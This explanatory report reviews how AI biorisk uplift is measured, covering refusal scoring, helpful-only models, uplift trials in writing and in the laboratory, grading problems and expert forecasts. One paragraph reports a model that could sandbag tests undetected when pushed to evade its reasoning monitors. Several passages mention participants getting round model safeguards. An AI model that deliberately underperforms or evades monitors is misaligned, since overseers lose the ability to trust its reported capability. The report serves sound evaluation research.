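A model may be able to do more than its score shows. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer attempts or different supporting software might bring out more ability. Trying to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. One of the most demanding methods is to train the model for the harmful task itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, rewarding the model for success (reinforcement learning) on tasks related to creating biological threats while it could browse the web.

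Refusals are a more common cause of low scores. Models often decline questions that look dangerous, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer. They can count it as wrong, leave the question out or count it as correct. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra's raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, is equivalent to 38 correct answers, or 63%. With refusals and incomplete answers counted as correct, the score is equivalent to 54, or 90%. Leaving out the 16 questions that make up the difference would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The expert threshold is 80%, so Astra fails under the first method and passes under the other two.

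None of the three methods is right for every purpose. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on the model's score. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the model refuses many questions. For example, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but Claude refused more than 90% of the questions, and these were left out of its score.

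Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't have the trained habit of refusing. SecureBio found that the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused one task outright, while the helpful-only version set a record on it. The helpful-only result shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the safeguarded result shows what the safeguards prevent when they work. An estimate of risk needs both results, along with the chance that the safeguards fail.

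A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected. This shows that Astra can hide its ability under pressure, but not that it does so of its own accord. Sandbagging couldn't explain Astra's high scores on the tests for novices. It matters much more for the Critical tests, where OpenAI's case for not adding stronger safeguards depends on low scores. OpenAI got similar results on these tests with helpful-only versions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores, but a helpful-only model could also sandbag.

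## Trials on paper and computer tasks

Unlike a benchmark, an uplift trial includes human participants. Researchers set two groups the same task, give one group an AI system, and compare the results. In most trials so far, participants have produced a written answer, a plan or code, because laboratory work is slower and more expensive to test.

### How an uplift trial works

The control group gets everything except the AI system, including the same task, time and internet access. If people with a model write plans that earn 60 points out of 100 on average and the control group's plans earn 40, the model probably accounts for the extra 20. The control group's result is the trial's baseline, and it is usually a pre-AI baseline because researchers bar the group from all chatbots and AI-written search summaries, not just the model they are testing.

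This reasoning works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If participants could choose their group, people who were good with chatbots might pick the AI group and do better for reasons other than access to the AI. Random assignment prevents this, though in a very small trial one group can still end up with stronger participants by chance.

Graders should not know which answers came from which group, or their opinions about AI may affect the marks. Researchers should also state in advance which outcome they will use to judge whether the AI system had an effect. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a trial makes 50 comparisons, two or three will therefore be "significant" on average even if the AI system has no effect, and researchers who choose their outcome afterwards could report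 only those.

### The first trials

RAND ran one of the first trials, using language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three played attackers, each in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

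Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference was far from significant, since a gap at least this large would arise 64% of the time if the models had no effect (p = 0.64). But 12 teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A 95% interval calculated from the published team scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

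Refusals also make the result hard to interpret. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines, which made them partly a second control group. The other model refused less often, but its users often had to ask several times and then check the answers. Because the trial tested the models with their safeguards on, it is weak evidence about what they could have contributed without those safeguards.

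Mouton and colleagues later added a team that was skilled at getting round a model's refusals. Its plan received the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed the plan's strong biology mainly to careful reading of published papers. The graders also scored this plan without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two more teams, with operational experience but little background in biology or language models, scored only 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model, so a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

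OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Participants did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

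Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons, since it had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no adjustment. It adds that significance tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, while missing a danger may be the more serious mistake here. With only about 25 people in each arm of each group, the trial could detect only very large effects.

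The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. The biologists' larger gain therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which reduced how much GPT-4 could help.

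Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both trials' limitations were too serious to treat their findings as conclusive. That was a fair reading at the time, and both trials used models that are now long out of date.

### Novices who outscored experts

Later models produced a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let novices use several leading models from 2025 together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

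Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the two sets of coding tasks, each either with or without AI.

Across all the tasks, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being right that novices without it had, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The odds ratio overstates the rise in accuracy more when people already do fairly well. For someone who is right half the time, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, less than double.

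| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the shorter coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | No expert score |
| Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No expert score |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was a test of molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests, so the results don't show that a novice with AI would outscore an expert given equal time. This difference in time doesn't affect the comparison between the novices with AI and the control group.

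AI made no significant difference on the 13-hour task. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave everyone the key research paper, so both groups had to interpret a text rather than search the literature. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and the models sometimes refused to help. If providing the paper was the reason, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find the right knowledge, and an attacker who already had that knowledge would gain less.

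The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that many were ignoring good advice or failing to ask for it. The measured uplift could therefore grow as people get used to these tools, even if the models stay the same. But deferring helps only when the model is right, because a novice who copies everything will also copy its errors.

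Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants in the trial had experience testing language models, so they may not represent novices in general. The researchers also couldn't rule out that people in the control condition had secretly used AI, which would have made the measured uplift too small. However, most of the written-task participants were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat.

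The trial is often relevant to arguments about safeguards, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This is limited evidence that safeguards are easy to bypass, because the figure comes largely from an automated analysis of what participants wrote after each task. Those who didn't mention refusals may have been answering questions that didn't trigger the safeguards.

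AI also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. Such overconfidence could lead to more failed attempts among real attackers.

### Anthropic's trials

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. It reported that even the best plan from an early trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as notable, and say it contributed to the stricter safeguards on Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using as few as 8 to 10 people.

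In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience. In the first, they had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point scoring scheme that included 18 critical points where a single error would make the whole procedure fail.

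The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and did significantly better than the six with only the internet. Ten people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors. The best protocols written with either model had two errors, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had said beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists added little on this measure.

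The groups were small, so differences between models need to be interpreted with caution. People using Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using Opus 4.6, but they had four days for the work instead of three. The extra day, or a few stronger participants, could easily explain the difference.

In the second trial, ten biologists were asked to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the results show roughly how good the plans were but not how much AI improved them. The graders thought the results resembled those of earlier models, but that is a much looser comparison than one with a control group.

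Anthropic repeated the planning exercise in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, this time using five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. It reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak participant could noticeably increase the apparent uplift.

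In a defensive task, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist instead. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. If the six pairs were equally good, that would happen by luck one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Mythos 5 having removed the specialists' advantage, but it doesn't show that the generalists were better.

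Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did marginally better, although graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Neither exercise included specialists and generalists working without AI, so Anthropic couldn't measure how large the gap between them was to begin with. It relied instead on graders' estimates that the first exercise's work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

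*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the world-class specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that the conclusion depends heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. These trials also take a lot of work, and Anthropic may leave them out for models that don't advance the frontier.

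### Different people and different barriers

The trials showed no clear effect in 2023 but a large one in 2025 and 2026. Better models are probably a major reason for the change, but the participants and tasks changed too.

| Trial | Who took part | Barrier tested | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Mixed teams, most with some biology | Planning a whole attack | Yes |
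| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Biologists and students | Finding information for each stage | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Knowledge of laboratory problems and biological software | Yes |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | Biologists | Writing a complete procedure | Yes |
| Anthropic, crop protection | Specialist and generalist biologists | Specialist design knowledge | No |

A RAND team that included a biologist could find and understand many of the relevant papers without help. Zhang's novices often couldn't, so a model could help them much more. A fair test of how much the models themselves had improved would give several generations of models to similar people with the same task. Only some of Anthropic's comparisons come close to doing this.

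Zhang's trial is better evidence about people with no training, and Anthropic's 2026 trials are better evidence about people who already have scientific skill. None of the trials tested a state programme. The participants also had no criminal intent and didn't need to hide what they were doing.

### What a good grade is worth

Nobody carries out the plans in these tasks, so a grade is an expert's prediction or a comparison with an answer key. A grader may miss an error or mark down an unusual idea that would have worked. Graders may also reward good presentation. In Zhang's trial, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. These differences could also help a grader guess which answers had AI help. OpenAI suspected that GPT-4 had improved the completeness scores partly because models write down details that people find but don't bother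 to record.

A bigger problem is that points are added together, whereas an attack fails if any essential step fails. A plan can score 95% and still have no chance of working as written, if one of the missing points is essential. Researchers have tried to account for this in their scoring. OpenAI gave no credit for advanced steps if the participant had missed a basic step they depended on. RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high score in one couldn't fully make up for a low score in the other. One of its teams scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average. Even this method is lenient, because a plan that scored 9 and 1 would get 3, when its real chance of success would be close to zero.

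Anthropic's count of critical errors is more informative, but the average can still be misleading. If errors were equally likely at each of the 18 critical points and independent of one another, an average of 6.6 errors, the result with Opus 4.6, would mean that about 0.03% of protocols had none. An average of 4.3, the result with Mythos Preview, would raise this to about 0.7%, and an average of 1.8 would raise it to about 15%. The moderate drop from 6.6 to 4.3 would therefore make a protocol without critical errors about 27 times as likely, but the chance would still be below 1%. Real errors are not independent, since some people are much more careful than others and some steps are hard for everyone, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

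A critical error in a written protocol might not end a real attempt. Someone doing the work could notice that a step had failed, describe the problem to the model and try again, as the rocket builders in Yemen did. But an unskilled person could also fail with a perfect protocol, and Anthropic says that even with one, a significant gap would remain between writing this procedure and carrying it out. Only laboratory trials can test how often people recover from mistakes or fail despite good instructions.

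Recovery also depends on who is using the model. Anthropic found in its tests of Mythos 5.1 that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A protocol that a biologist writes with the model is therefore a poor guide to what a novice would produce with it, even if both ask the same questions.

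## Laboratory trials: whether AI helps people do the work

Researchers have rarely put novices in a working laboratory to see whether AI helps them do the work. Most such trials have been very short or had ten participants or fewer. The one large trial with public results had 153 participants and tested models from mid-2025.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

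Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. Those who failed could try again, and after two attempts four people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three successes in the control group, but they describe only one on each attempt, which makes two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a novice could do alone.

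The pilot was more useful for showing what can go wrong in such a trial. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, which often told them to press a red button on equipment without one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The task was also too easy. Most people in the control group could do much of it, which left little room for AI to improve results.

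Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests don't suit these studies, because participants vary widely and the groups are small. They would rather record in detail where each participant succeeds or fails. Such records can help explain how AI helps, but estimating marginal risk also requires knowing how much it helps, and ten people are too few to measure that.

### The Active Site trial

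Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants were mostly undergraduates, about half of them in biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

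Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

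The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The control group could read papers and watch videos, but the researchers blocked its access to AI tools. Neither group could ask other people for help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

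Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

### What nine successes can settle

Only nine participants succeeded in total, so one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site points out. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%. Given the five successes in the control group, at least 13 people with AI would have had to succeed for the AI group's lead to be statistically significant. If AI had doubled the success rate, only about ten would have been expected to succeed, so the trial would probably have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36%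 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers had planned for a much clearer result, expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish (roughly 14 and 31 people). The trial had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The work was much harder for novices than the pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes in both groups.

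The trial limits absolute uplift more tightly than relative uplift. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes an increase of 10 points, which Righetti proposed as a sign that AI had lowered the laboratory barrier. The comparison is rough because Righetti proposed testing science graduates on a complete procedure over three months, while the trial tested mostly undergraduates on separate tasks over eight weeks. But the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give ordinary novices that much help.

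A smaller increase could still matter. The trial can't rule out that AI raises novices' success in the laboratory from 6.6% to 13%, which would roughly double the expected harm from this kind of attacker, other things being equal.

### Signs of help on single tasks

More people completed each task than completed the whole core sequence, so the results for single tasks depend less on one or two individuals.

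| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells (P = 0.059), where participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who may have quit when the work was going badly, and the two groups may no longer have been alike. The researchers also did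 not adjust for testing several tasks.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It treats the tasks as related and allows for differences in participants' skill, so results on one task help to estimate the effect on another. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers ran this analysis only because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

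The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task figure across the three tasks would overstate the increase as almost threefold.

Participants with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at all of them except the last step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who start quickly can put a group ahead at several steps. Partial progress could still matter, because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, but the trial can't show whether the people who got further would eventually have finished.

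### Wrong choices on a computer

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. They studied participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before starting the physical work, participants had to use a computer to choose what to combine and how. The information they needed was available to them, so a language model might have been especially useful at this step.

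The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Many of them had also requested incorrect ones, and the notebooks showed that many then used the wrong combination. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they did in their last attempt.

| Outcome on the DNA task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a combination that could not work | 27 |
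| Used a workable combination with the wrong method | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count of 56. Of the 65 people who failed the task, 31 had made a wrong choice on the computer, and only 17 had made a workable one. Lack of manual skill therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

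The 41% is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the other 31 would have failed even with the right combination, the true rate among the 60 who requested materials would be 20%. Classifying people by their last attempt could also hide some practical failures. Someone might have started with the right combination, made a handling mistake, and then switched to a wrong one because they blamed the combination.

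Even perfect advice at this step might not have changed the trial's main result. If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If the number who completed all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from four to about eight. That is more than the control group's five, but well short of the 13 needed for statistical significance.

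### Skill, advice and knowing what to ask

A lack of hands-on skill may be one reason for the weak result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people wanted to see how the work was done. The 17 people who failed after making a workable choice also fit this explanation. But 42 of the 76 people without AI learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This gives some support to Jia and colleagues' argument that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills, although the same novices did badly on other tasks.

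Bad advice is clearly part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended incorrect materials for the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the control group but got them right at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice will struggle to notice such errors and may spend several days on an experiment that cannot work.

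Some of the bad advice may have come from incomplete questions, since novices can easily leave out details the model needs. Participants' use of the models varied from almost none to very heavy, and many never used the image features. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers tested this, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavier use.

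Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI users' falling confidence probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

These explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. If the main problem was a lack of manual skill, better text answers will help only a little. If it was bad advice, a more accurate model could help immediately, even if its users are no more skilled. If people didn't know how to ask, uplift could grow as they gain experience, or as models get better at working out what a confused user needs.

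Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and handle poorly written questions much better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, so the 2025 result is a poor basis for reassurance about current models. The reanalysis partly supports SecureBio's wider argument that inexperience is a weak defence. Mak helped to write both pieces, so an independent check of the classification would be useful.

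A reanalysis can't show how much difference correct advice would have made, because the participants are no longer there to act on it, misunderstand it or ask a follow-up question. A new model might answer an old question correctly and still leave a novice unable to do the next step. The table also breaks down failures only for people with AI. Without the same breakdown for the control group, we can't tell whether the models led people to worse choices than a search engine did. The DNA choice is also a favourable case for AI, because the right answer can be worked out on a computer. Better advice there doesn't imply better results in work that depends on manual skill and observation.

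As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating its method. That month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. The benchmark may show whether models give better advice, but it can't replace a trial because no novice takes part.

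### Cost, timing and realism

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, drew several lessons from it in a post published by METR. The trial cost $1.9 million. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive. Finding people who could run it was harder than paying for it. Four people worked on it full time for more than a year, because they had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and then supervise the laboratory.

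Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model at very little cost, but a trial needs new participants. Righetti answers that many benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models outscore experts, and that most of a trial's costs are fixed. He adds that it is easy to give participants another model. That is true when everyone in the AI group can choose among several models, as they did here, but comparing the models would require a separate group for each.

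Detecting smaller effects would also require more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. A longer trial or somewhat easier tasks could reduce the number by raising the success rate. But easier tasks would be less like a real attack, and if they were too easy, the trial would have the same problem as the Los Alamos pilot.

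Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Righetti counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants received one of them, GPT-5, with about two weeks left, and another, Claude Opus 4.1, in the final week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

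Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, and using them to check what benchmark results mean. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model. This works only if the risk between trials is tolerable and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop.

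It isn't clear whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help in the real world. Righetti thinks the risk of underestimating matters more for safety testing. People may need more than eight weeks to learn to use the models well, and other companies may later build tools that make a model more useful. Participants also could use the AI models only during sessions and could not study at home, while an attacker could work on the problem all day.

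Other features of the trial made success more likely than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, nobody was trying to catch them, and they practised the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These conditions probably raised success in both groups, so it is unclear whether they made uplift look larger or smaller. The trial missed some of AI's effect if AI is good at helping people set up a laboratory or plan a long project. But if those steps would have stopped nearly everyone even with AI, its help with the laboratory work matters less.

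The ban on asking other people for help is easier to fix. It stopped outside advice from obscuring the effect of AI, but a real novice could post a question on a forum. Future trials could let both groups do this and still compare people with and without AI.

### The missing trials with experts

A common objection to the Active Site trial is that it tested novices rather than experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new model years before novices do. On this view, a trial with novices gives a late warning. Biological attackers also need not be novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a scientist sent the anthrax letters.

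The usual argument for studying novices is the one Righetti gave for his choice of scenario, that they far outnumber experts and have more room to improve. But AI might still save experts time or help them with techniques outside their own field. Novices are therefore a reasonable group to study for attacks with known agents, but a poor guide to how much AI would help a skilled team trying to make something new.

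People with partial training may be the most neglected group. A biology graduate who has used some of the techniques but not others could catch many of a model's mistakes and still need its help. The Active Site trial found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but it checked this only for the task of growing cells and excluded anyone with substantial experience in the main techniques.

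No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts. The evidence about experts comes mainly from written tasks, such as those in Anthropic's trials with biologists, and from cases in which the company detected scientists misusing Claude. Neither shows how much more an expert achieves in the laboratory with AI than without it.

Experts differ in skill much more than novices do, so chance could easily put the stronger people in one group. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, much as Zhang and colleagues did with novices on written questions. Half would start with AI and half without, so that practice didn't favour either condition. But an expert who started with AI could learn a useful method from the model and then use it in the task without AI, which would make the model look less helpful than it was. The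 two tasks would also have to be equally hard.

Choosing what to measure is difficult in trials with experts, because they may complete a familiar procedure almost every time. A trial would then have to measure how long they took or how many mistakes they made. In his post for METR, Righetti gives the example of a team of experts using AI to design a new weapon, where success is harder to define than for an established procedure. Such a study would also need stricter oversight, and experts are harder to recruit than novices. He thinks these studies are feasible with careful design and wants researchers to start piloting them now, before anyone urgently needs the results.

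## Expert forecasts of the added risk

Even a perfect trial would show only how AI changes people's work in a laboratory, not how likely an epidemic is. There are no data on that likelihood, because no AI-enabled biological attack is known to have happened. Transformer gives this as the reason well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Researchers have therefore asked specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate what a test result implies about the risk of harm.

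Researchers use conditional questions to estimate how much risk forecasters think AI adds. For example, they might ask how likely a large outbreak would be in 2028 if a trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The difference between a forecaster's answers for two possible trial results shows how much the forecaster thinks the result matters.

Researchers can also check whether each forecaster's answers are consistent, because an overall forecast should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a trial will find large uplift, and puts the risk of an outbreak at 2% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast should be 0.29%.

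### If AI matched the best virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of capability by early 2026, and for others with safeguards in place.

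| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists' forecasts for the capability scenarios were similar. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The 0.3% already includes the risk from whatever AI systems the experts expected to exist in 2028, so the increase is not the marginal risk of AI as a whole.

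The median forecast was slightly lower for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus than for a high score on a written test, even though the first seems much closer to a catastrophe. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign of broader abilities, or the difference may be noise.

The experts expected the safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk. But in the scenario they were given, developers kept frontier models closed and made their refusals harder to bypass, and major economies made screening compulsory. The forecast is therefore little evidence of how well safeguards on closed models would work while capable open-weight models are also available.

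Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel, in August 2025 or later, the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%. The two surveys used different people and different definitions of an outbreak, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a high score may have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it.

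A known flaw in conditional forecasts could explain this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election in which forecasters expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, but only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad. The forecast would be correct even if the opposition's policies did no harm. Similarly, if AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would have advanced much faster in general than these experts expected. Their 1.5% may include the effects of that other progress, so it doesn't measure how much danger this one ability adds.

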